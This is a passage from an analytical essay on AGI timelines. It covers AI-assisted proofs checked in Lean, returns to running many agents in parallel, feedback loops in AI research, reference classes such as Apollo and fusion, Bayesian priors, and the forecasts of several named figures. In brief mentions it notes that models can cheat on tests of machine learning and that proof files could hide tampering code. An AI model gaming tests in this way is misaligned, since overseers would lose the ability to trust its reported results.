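Independent checks are rarer. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of other people's attempts at their own questions. Still, good engineering and weak research are what one would expect from Anthropic's index, in which Claude does a great deal of the work but makes relatively few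 of the decisions.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics gives better evidence on whether AI systems can find ideas, because outsiders can check the results. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write out every step of a proof so that a program can check it. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem.

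Since September, AI systems have produced results on several well-known problems:

| Result | What people supplied | What the AI supplied | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | The problem, and an earlier line of attack on it | A proof, from about 10,000 agents running at once for 88 hours | A complete Lean version |
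| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI, 6 October) | The problem, and many ideas that people had tried | A proof that combined them | Experts have worked through it |
| Placing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points (Nathaniel Craig with GPT-6 Astra, 15 November) | A strategy for refining the construction | Most of the detailed proof | Parts in Lean; major questions remain open |
| VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different (Anthropic and OpenAI separately, 23 November) | The problem, posed in 1979 | Both proofs, and Anthropic's paper | Lean accepts both; only AI readers have judged whether Anthropic's formal statements match the original question |
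| A quantum theory of gravity (Venkatesa Chandrasekaran with GPT-6 Astra, 25 November) | A physicist who directed the work | About 400 million tokens of work | None; physicists dispute it |

The last three rows draw on VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a trade publication's account, so their division of credit is approximate. Craig calls his result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". No formal check exists for the gravity paper, so specialists will need a long time to find out whether its 83 pages of physics are original, wrong or both.

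The first two rows are better supported. Hours before OpenAI's announcement on Navier–Stokes, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They were building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. The close timing suggests that earlier human work had brought the problem within reach. The quasi-Riemann proof came in a release of more than 350 findings, some of which OpenAI later corrected or withdrew, according to Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*. The proof has held up, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes it as unusual among AI proofs because human experts have unpacked it.

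### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating this is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can't exceed roughly the square root of the number one counts up to, multiplied by a slowly growing factor, which gives a limit of about 1.1 million for a trillion. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function: apart from some trivial ones, they all have a real part of exactly one half. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts all stay at least some fixed distance below 1.

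Anthropic's mathematicians had been using Claude on the problem since at least the summer. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new partial result about the zeta function. On 20 November Alpöge announced a full proof, found with Claude, that also covered a more general version of the hypothesis.

Alpöge's own account, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depended on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique by applying a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with finding the right length for the series. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested making the length the square root of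 X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

The person contributed the opening analogy and a central device, and the AI supplied the crucial later steps. This account is one participant's recollection, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but his admission that he doesn't fully understand the proof is hardly self-serving.

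He published no readable paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where specialists had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
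3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the same as Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered with them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement being proved 20 months before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument.

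Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which passed the same kinds of check.

Human understanding is well behind. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules require at least two years of scrutiny after publication in a qualifying journal, according to the news agency IANS.

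On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a rival proof came to light in a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford had written without AI. Mathematicians have since raised problems with it, some found with the help of AI models, and it may not hold up. If it does, Masullo will have reached the same result alone at about the same time, and it will look more like Claude saved months than decades.

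### From proofs to AI research

The proof is fairly strong evidence that AI systems can help produce new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that his colleagues prized the problem because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new link found between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but thought people might have lacked the courage or foresight to combine them. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Nobody can say how new its ideas are until mathematicians can read it.

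Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI also considers a less alarming reading, that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But even a model limited in this way could help find missing breakthroughs, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and programming.

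The more important difference is how easily researchers can check an answer. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the shorter Riemann proof took five hours, while researchers have not agreed on a test for continual learning. A company may have to spend months training a large model to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. Small experiments can mislead, as when the first scaling laws led developers to build models too large for their data. Models can also cheat on tests of machine learning, while the Lean checkers are built to withstand tampering.

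Some AI research is easy to check too. Reaching the same loss with less computing power is a precise goal, and engineers can often test a change on a small model within a day. Most past gains in efficiency came from many such small changes, so AI systems should be able to speed up that part of the work first. The missing abilities, such as continual learning, are harder because someone has to design tests for them, and models are still poor at that. If a researcher designed a good test of continual learning, thousands of agents could start work on it the same day. The wait for such abilities may therefore depend more on how long people take to state the problem than on how long AI takes to solve it.

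De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that these proofs give none. The objection may or may not hold in mathematics, but it has little force in AI development. Developers already use methods that nobody fully understands, and a training method that worked for unknown reasons would still fill a gap in the plan. The lack of understanding matters more for safety, because a company could build its next model with a technique that none of its staff could explain.

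### Adding more agents

Even if AI systems can find new ideas, the search speeds up only if running more of them produces ideas faster. Ramez Naam argues that it mostly doesn't, because many agents working in parallel finish easy work sooner but add little on harder problems.

Naam ranks processes by how fast output grows with input. If output is proportional to input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, since each tenfold increase in input adds only the same fixed amount of output. Naam interprets the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse. He contrasts these results with the assumptions in models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson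 assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments therefore grew roughly as tokens to the power of 0.1. This figure may understate what agents can do, since experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments or other work. But a shortage of chips would also hold back a million AI researchers.

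The Navier–Stokes result looks like a counterexample. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Naam replies that we know how many agents OpenAI ran but not how much the extra ones contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with 100 agents.

If each of n independent attempts at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in 10,000, a hundred attempts give a 1% chance and 10,000 attempts give 63%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Large numbers of attempts are more useful on problems like Navier–Stokes, where a computer can pick out the one correct proof from thousands of failures. Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so their attempts are not fully independent and the gain is smaller than the formula gives.

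Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essays, replies that he isn't sure how much this matters while the models are improving so steadily. A better model raises p in the formula. If p rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then 100 agents have the same 63% chance that 10,000 had before. Smith's reply doesn't refute Naam's point about swarms, but it means that weak returns to extra copies need not slow progress overall.

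### Whether the loop sustains itself

The strongest claim about automated research is that better AI finds improvements that make AI better still. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, a loop of strength r multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − r), and a loop of strength 1 is just able to sustain itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so progress would be 11% to 25% faster than without the feedback. At 0.5 it would be twice as fast, and as r approaches 1 the multiplier grows without limit.

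Naam says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. He also expects the loop to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and he doubts that parallel agents will supply them. If the Riemann proof contains new ideas, that is a reason to question his doubt about parallel agents, but not the measurements behind the rest of his argument.

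Progress can also be fast without a strong feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that growing computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective compute roughly tenfold each year (11.25 before rounding), with growing investment contributing a factor of about 2.5. If each tenfold increase produces the same gain in ability, as under Naam's logarithmic returns, ability rises by a steady amount every year, which roughly matches Epoch's index. If investment stopped growing, the yearly factor would fall to 4.5 and the yearly gains would shrink to a little over 60% of their former size. Automated research would then have to make up the difference, mostly by improving algorithms faster.

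In a runaway loop, each doubling would take less time than the last. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems run into frictions long before that and that growth usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where the frictions will set in for AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Most of the evidence that could settle the matter comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

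## How the comparison changes timeline estimates

NASA landed people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy called for it. If building AGI is the same kind of project, a forecaster could estimate when it will be finished by adding eight years to the date AI developers started. But people disagree about that date and about whether Apollo's duration is the right one to use.

### What year it is on Apollo's calendar

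Kennedy's commitment to Apollo has an exact date, but the equivalent commitment for AI could be dated to any of three years. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers published their scaling laws and the company released GPT-3, and some people concluded that the remaining work was to build bigger models. In 2023, GPT-4 came out and investors began to commit very large sums. In 2026, one company's planned spending, as a share of the American economy, passed Apollo's peak. Adding Apollo's eight years to those dates gives 2028, 2031 and 2034.

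The table repeats the sum with other durations from the history of rockets and the atomic bomb.

| AI's starting year | Manhattan Project (3.5 years) | Kennedy's speech to the landing (8 years) | First V-2 to pass 80 km to the landing (27 years) | Rocket equation to the landing (66 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2023–24 | 2028 | 2047 | 2086 |
| 2023 | 2026–27 | 2031 | 2050 | 2089 |
| 2026 | 2029–30 | 2034 | 2053 | 2092 |

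Moving the start from 2020 to 2026 delays the estimated arrival of AGI by six years, but matching 2020 to 1903, when Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, instead of to 1961 delays it by 58. Neither year is a good match for 2020. Tsiolkovsky could use his equation to compare a rocket's speed with the speed needed to reach the Moon, and researchers still can't use the scaling laws to make a similar comparison for AGI. But he had no engine, while OpenAI in 2020 had a working model that improved each time the company spent more on it, so in that respect it was much closer to von Braun in 1961.

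### The runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper, Levin and Maas tried to define the point from which a timeline should be counted. They say a field reaches its "runway" when theorists have made the key breakthroughs and stated the remaining questions clearly enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish within several years. They call such a project a "runway sprint", and their two examples are Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

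Their argument depends on a problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. They point out that the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so thousands of engineers would have had nothing to work on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and money could speed up each one.

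Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AI was probably approaching the "runway", the point from which a large, well-funded project could build AGI, but had not reached it. They inferred this mostly from laboratories' plans and funding. Almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas argued that those companies would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

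At least one private company now plans to spend more on AI, as a share of GDP, than the United States spent on Apollo at its peak. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP, which Levin and Maas put at $80 billion a year in 2020 and which would be roughly $125 billion today. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026, or over 0.6% of GDP. Levin and Maas had assumed that the private sector could not afford a sprint.

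By their own reasoning, this should count as evidence that the field has reached the runway, but the evidence is weaker than the sum suggests. Alphabet's data centres also run its search, advertising and cloud businesses, and the company expects customers to cover the cost of building them. It could sensibly build many of them even if it thought AGI was a century away, whereas a Saturn V had hardly any use besides going to the Moon. Several companies are also buying similar equipment for similar work, while NASA ran one programme. The spending does show that AI development no longer lacks money.

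Levin and Maas also describe a world with no runway, where progress continues at its usual pace until one last theoretical discovery, which takes few resources to implement, turns existing machines into AGI. They thought this unlikely because the most comparable projects had all needed large-scale engineering. Such a discovery would resemble the kind of brain-like method that Byrnes has in mind. In that case, Apollo's duration and budget would not help forecasters.

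### Projects that had a plan and fell short

The comparable projects on their list are Apollo, the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and LIGO, an observatory for gravitational waves. All five succeeded. People remember Apollo as a model of planning partly because it worked, so a forecaster who looks for precedents among famous projects will mostly find successes. A fairer comparison group would be every project whose leaders thought at the start that they had a workable plan.

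Fusion power belongs in that group. Physicists knew by the end of the 1930s that the Sun shines by fusing light nuclei, and in 1952 the United States exploded a fusion bomb. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it takes in.

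The physics of fusion was therefore settled, and researchers had a target almost as definite as escape speed. But they could not hold fuel steady at around 100 million degrees for long enough, because it leaked in ways their theories had not predicted. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California finally got more energy out of the fuel than the laser had put into it. The equipment still drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released, and nobody has yet opened a fusion power station.

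Low funding explains some of fusion's delay. A 1976 US government plan estimated that a large increase in spending might produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990 and that flat spending might never produce one. Actual spending later fell below the flat level. Levin and Maas put the cost of the international reactor ITER at just under $2 billion a year, shared among several countries. Fusion shows that known physics is not enough for a quick result, but nobody has pursued it with an Apollo-sized budget.

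Two planned AI programmes also fell short. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, roughly $400 million effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The engineers finished working prototypes, but by then ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper, and few customers wanted the project's machines. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993 at about $100 million a year. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Levin and Maas write that DARPA "effectively misjudged that it was on the runway".

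| Project | What its planners had | What they lacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942) | Physics, a definite target and money | A way to detonate plutonium, which they found | A bomb in about three and a half years |
| Apollo (1961) | Physics, a definite target and money | Stable engines and a chosen route, which they found | A landing in eight years |
| Fusion power (1950s) | Physics and a definite target | A reliable way to confine the fuel, and steady money | No power station after 70 years |
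| Fifth Generation (1982) | A schedule and a budget | A method that could handle ordinary language | Prototypes with little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (1983) | Military applications and a budget | The same | Partial results, and cuts to its AI work |

Counting only the first two programmes gives two successes out of two within ten years, while counting all five gives two out of five, and either list is defensible. Strategic Computing's spending as a share of GDP was less than a hundredth of Apollo's at its peak, so it is poor evidence about what happens when a government spends on Apollo's scale. The planners of both AI programmes wrote schedules for abilities that nobody knew how to produce. That may also be true of continual learning today, although current developers start with systems that already do most of what the Fifth Generation's planners wanted.

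### Seventy years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) found a way to estimate when AGI will arrive without deciding which project AI resembles most. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who learns each year only how much effort researchers have put in and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI, Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money than the person would cost.

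He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The calculation starts from the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that a sensible person would have given in 1956 to success in the first year. Each failure lowers the estimate, and after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(1/f + n). If f is one in 300, the chance is one in 370 after 70 failures. Multiplying together the chances of failing in each of the next m years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives

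chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With n = 70, m = 10 and f = 1/300, the formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%. With f = 1/50, it gives 10/129, or 7.8%. Davidson looked 16 years ahead, from 2020 to 2036, after 64 failed years. For f = 1/300, his table gives 4.2%, which matches the formula's result of 16/(299 + 64 + 16).

If f is 1, the formula becomes m/(n + m), which is the Lindy's Law calculation that Scott Alexander used for new paradigms. A smaller f has the same effect as adding imaginary years of failure. Setting f to 1/300 is like assuming that researchers had already failed for 299 years before 1956.

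The choice of f matters most, and Davidson based it on several reference classes. He considered the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Using that median directly would make f about one in 76 and the chance for the next ten years about 6.5%. But his list leaves out the fields that failed, so he adjusted for this and chose one in 300 as his conservative estimate and one in 50 as his optimistic one. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

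A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the method, objected that nobody can say what a "first trial" is, so its probability means nothing. There was no such event, but this barely affects the results. Suppose each trial is a month instead of a year, and the first-trial probability f is set so that the chance of success in the first 299 years is still 50%. The chance for the next ten years is still 2.6%. The result depends mainly on how long someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take, and that question makes sense even if the answer is a guess.

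Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It is higher than 4.2% mainly because he also tried counting researchers' working years and computing power as trials. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. He also gave some weight to a start in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Starting in 2000 raises the 2036 estimate from 12% to 19% if f is one in 50, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is one in 300. In his model, unlike in the Apollo calculation, the start date has little effect on the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take centuries.

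The method deliberately ignores all evidence about how good AI systems are. Davidson lists this as a weakness and notes that some people consider that evidence the most important. He meant the result as a prior to be updated with it.

### Weighing execution against missing ideas

A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI is an execution problem can estimate a date for each case and average the two. The figures below are illustrative and show how the average depends on the assumptions.

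Suppose first that AGI is an execution problem starting in 2026, with a median duration of eight years, matching Apollo's. Large projects overrun more often than they finish early, so this estimate uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration is normally distributed. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the project has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 4.9 and 13.2 years, and a 67% chance of finishing within ten.

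Now suppose that two breakthroughs are missing, that the average wait for each is ten years, and that researchers need the first before they can look for the second. The chance that both arrive within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/10) × (1 + t/10)

For ten years this is 1 − 2/e, or 26%, the same as in the earlier table for a field that has produced one breakthrough a decade. The new table mixes the two pictures in different proportions. In its last column, the average wait for each breakthrough is half as long, as might happen if AI systems did much of the research.

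| Weight on execution | AGI within ten years | Median date | Within ten years, if breakthroughs come twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 2034 | 67% |
| 80% | 59% | 2035 | 66% |
| 50% | 47% | 2037 | 63% |
| 20% | 35% | 2040 | 61% |
| 0% | 26% | 2043 | 59% |

Lowering the probability that AGI is an execution problem from 80% to 20% delays the median arrival date by about five years, which is less than one might expect from how strongly people argue about it. The chance of a very long wait changes more. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after 30 years is under 1% if it is an execution problem and about 20% if two breakthroughs are missing.

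Doubling the rate of breakthroughs raises the ten-year probability from 26% to 59% under the second picture, and from 47% to 63% under the equal mixture. The choice between the two pictures then hardly affects a ten-year forecast, so someone who is convinced that AI can speed up research this much doesn't need to settle whether ideas are missing to make one.

However, the table assumes that AGI follows immediately after the second breakthrough. If developers then needed an eight-year engineering project, the chance within ten years would fall from 26% to about 4%, and the equal mixture would fall to 36%. Doubling the rate of breakthroughs would raise the 4% only to about 12%. The actual delay is probably between zero and eight years. Developers already have the data centres, and DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months, but neither fact shows how long a less familiar method would take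 to work at full scale. A forecaster would learn more from thinking about this delay than from adjusting the weights.

The estimate under the execution picture also depends on when the project started. If it began in 2020, six years have already passed, and the chance of finishing in the next ten, given that it hasn't finished yet, is 88% instead of 67%. The equal mixture then rises to 57%.

Evidence should change the weights. Suppose someone gives equal weight to AGI being an execution problem and to breakthroughs being missing. They then hear that models have used only known methods to learn an ability that sceptics thought needed a new idea. They judge that this had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is an execution problem, and a 30% chance if breakthroughs are missing. The weight on execution rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 47%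 to 54%. If the models had failed instead, the weight on execution would have fallen to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or 36%, and the ten-year chance to 41%.

The 60% and 30% depend on which idea the person thought was missing. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores should change the estimate of someone who thought language models could never handle unfamiliar puzzles. It should hardly change the estimate of someone who thinks the missing idea is continual learning, because the scores could rise just as fast if that person is right. Raising the weight on one picture from 20% to 80% takes evidence 16 times as likely under that picture as under the other, or four independent pieces that are each twice as likely.

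### What forecasters now expect

The widest survey, conducted in April and May, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

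Multiplying the 80% by the 25% implies that the experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%. The simple mixture gives 37% by the same year even with no weight on execution, or 14% if three breakthroughs are missing instead of two. So the median expert seems to expect either more missing breakthroughs than Hassabis does, or a long delay between having an idea and meeting a very demanding standard for AGI.

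The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute post that launched the panel, needed correcting after readers found that it had misreported answers to an earlier question of this kind.

Forecasters who follow AI more closely mostly give earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025, estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require the AI to be skilled with robots. They also warn that rewording a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

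The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* and then moved its dates back. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the project's December 2025 model put the automation of most software development in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. By this account, the older model relied heavily on AI improving itself, while the newer one includes limits on electricity, data centres and chips. In early 2026, two of the project's leaders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their own dates earlier because of Anthropic's rapid progress, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

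The project's main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power such a system needs. It therefore forecasts an execution problem and doesn't include a wait for an unknown idea the way the mixture does.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he kept his 50% estimate and disputed Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had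 arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. He didn't think GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI.

By the end of November, Legg had raised his probability of minimal AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. The article connects the change with that month's Riemann proof and new work in physics, but it quotes no explanation from Legg. The change implies new evidence about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't, which is a moderate update after such results. It is fairly hard to say how much a proof should affect the estimate, because minimal AGI concerns ordinary abilities, and models have been better at hard mathematics than at ordinary office work for some time.

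Legg's estimate can't have come from Apollo's schedule. If AI development is like executing a known plan, the chance of finishing by 2028 is only about 30% even with a 2020 start, and close to zero with a 2026 start. He must be relying on what he sees models do, or on his lower standard.

Hassabis, who handed over the running of Google DeepMind in August, has moved further. He said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in May that it would come in about 2030, give or take a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October he expected it in two to three years, partly because of progress with AI agents. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier dates. Based on the Davos figure, the middle of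 his range moved about five years earlier in nine months. The mixture's median moves by the same amount when the weight on execution goes from 20% to 80%.

In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. He may now expect those problems to be solved sooner without having concluded that they were only ever engineering problems. He has also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy.

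Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, compares Hassabis's January and May statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and agrees with the January one. At Davos that month, Hassabis said that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, and that current systems were "nowhere near". Marcus accepts that definition and expects no AGI this decade.

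Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent training on human feedback, expects the reverse. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. His reason corresponds to the last column of the mixture table, with a speed-up probably far greater than double.

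| Forecaster | When | What they are forecasting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at all non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Automation of most software development | May 2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
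| Legg | November 2026 | The cognitive tasks most people do | 65% by 2028 |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Not this decade |

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but Hassabis and Marcus use the same one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. The charity's later piece, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, describes opinion swinging towards short timelines after the first reasoning models, towards scepticism in 2025, and back towards short timelines in early 2026. It argues that over the same period AI "just gradually but relentlessly" became more useful each month. If so, much of the change in the estimates came from people reinterpreting a steady trend.

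### When trends should replace history

Apollo and fusion can be used to test how much history should count. In 1961, Davidson's formula would have put the chance of a Moon landing within ten years at 2.7% with f at one in 300, and 8.5% with f at one in 50, counting each of the 58 years since the rocket equation as a failure. NASA's planners, who knew the thrust of their engines and the weight they had to lift, expected to succeed in that time, and did. In 1955, four years into serious research on controlled fusion, the formula would have put the chance of success within 20 years at 6% or 27% with the same two values of f. Bhabha, who knew the physics, expected fusion to succeed in that time, but it did not.

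Direct evidence was more accurate than the formula when it measured the obstacles the engineers faced. NASA's calculations covered the weight of the rocket, which was most of the problem. Bhabha knew how much energy fusion releases, but the obstacle was the behaviour of the fuel, which nobody could yet predict. METR's time horizons are similarly good evidence about software tasks that a program can check, but much poorer evidence about choosing research questions or learning on the job.

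That suggests replacing part of the earlier mixture. If AGI corresponds to some length of task, a forecaster doesn't need Apollo's eight years, because METR's trend gives a date directly. If the trends since 2023 and since 2019 are extended, models would be able to do tasks that take people ten working years at some point between 2029 and 2031. Allowing for a slowdown, suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is then 90%. If AGI needs something the trend doesn't measure, the earlier 26% estimate for two missing breakthroughs still applies. Weighting the two cases equally gives a 58% chance. Putting 80% of the weight on the trend gives 77%, and putting 20% on it gives 39%. Using the trend raises the optimistic estimate from 67% to 90% and leaves the other at 26%, so the choice of weights matters more than it did with Apollo's schedule.

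The experts surveyed this spring seem to have given such trends little weight. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model could do with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the institute asked when that would reach eight hours. If the length kept doubling every 129 to 188 days, it would reach eight hours between February and July 2027, but the median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. They predicted about three and a half hours for the end of this year, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. One fast result doesn't prove that they were wrong about 2030, but it suggests that they should have relied more on the trend for the near future.

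The opposite mistake is to count the same trend several times. Going from Davidson's 2.6% to the mixture's 47% takes evidence about 32 times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. Starting from his more optimistic 7.8%, the evidence has to be only about ten times as likely. Five independent findings, each twice as likely if AGI is coming within ten years, would be enough for the larger jump. Time horizons, Epoch's index, ARC scores and the mathematical proofs aren't independent, because they all improve when the same few companies release better models. Together they may be worth two or three separate findings. Companies' spending is also partly a response to those results, so it adds less evidence than its size suggests.

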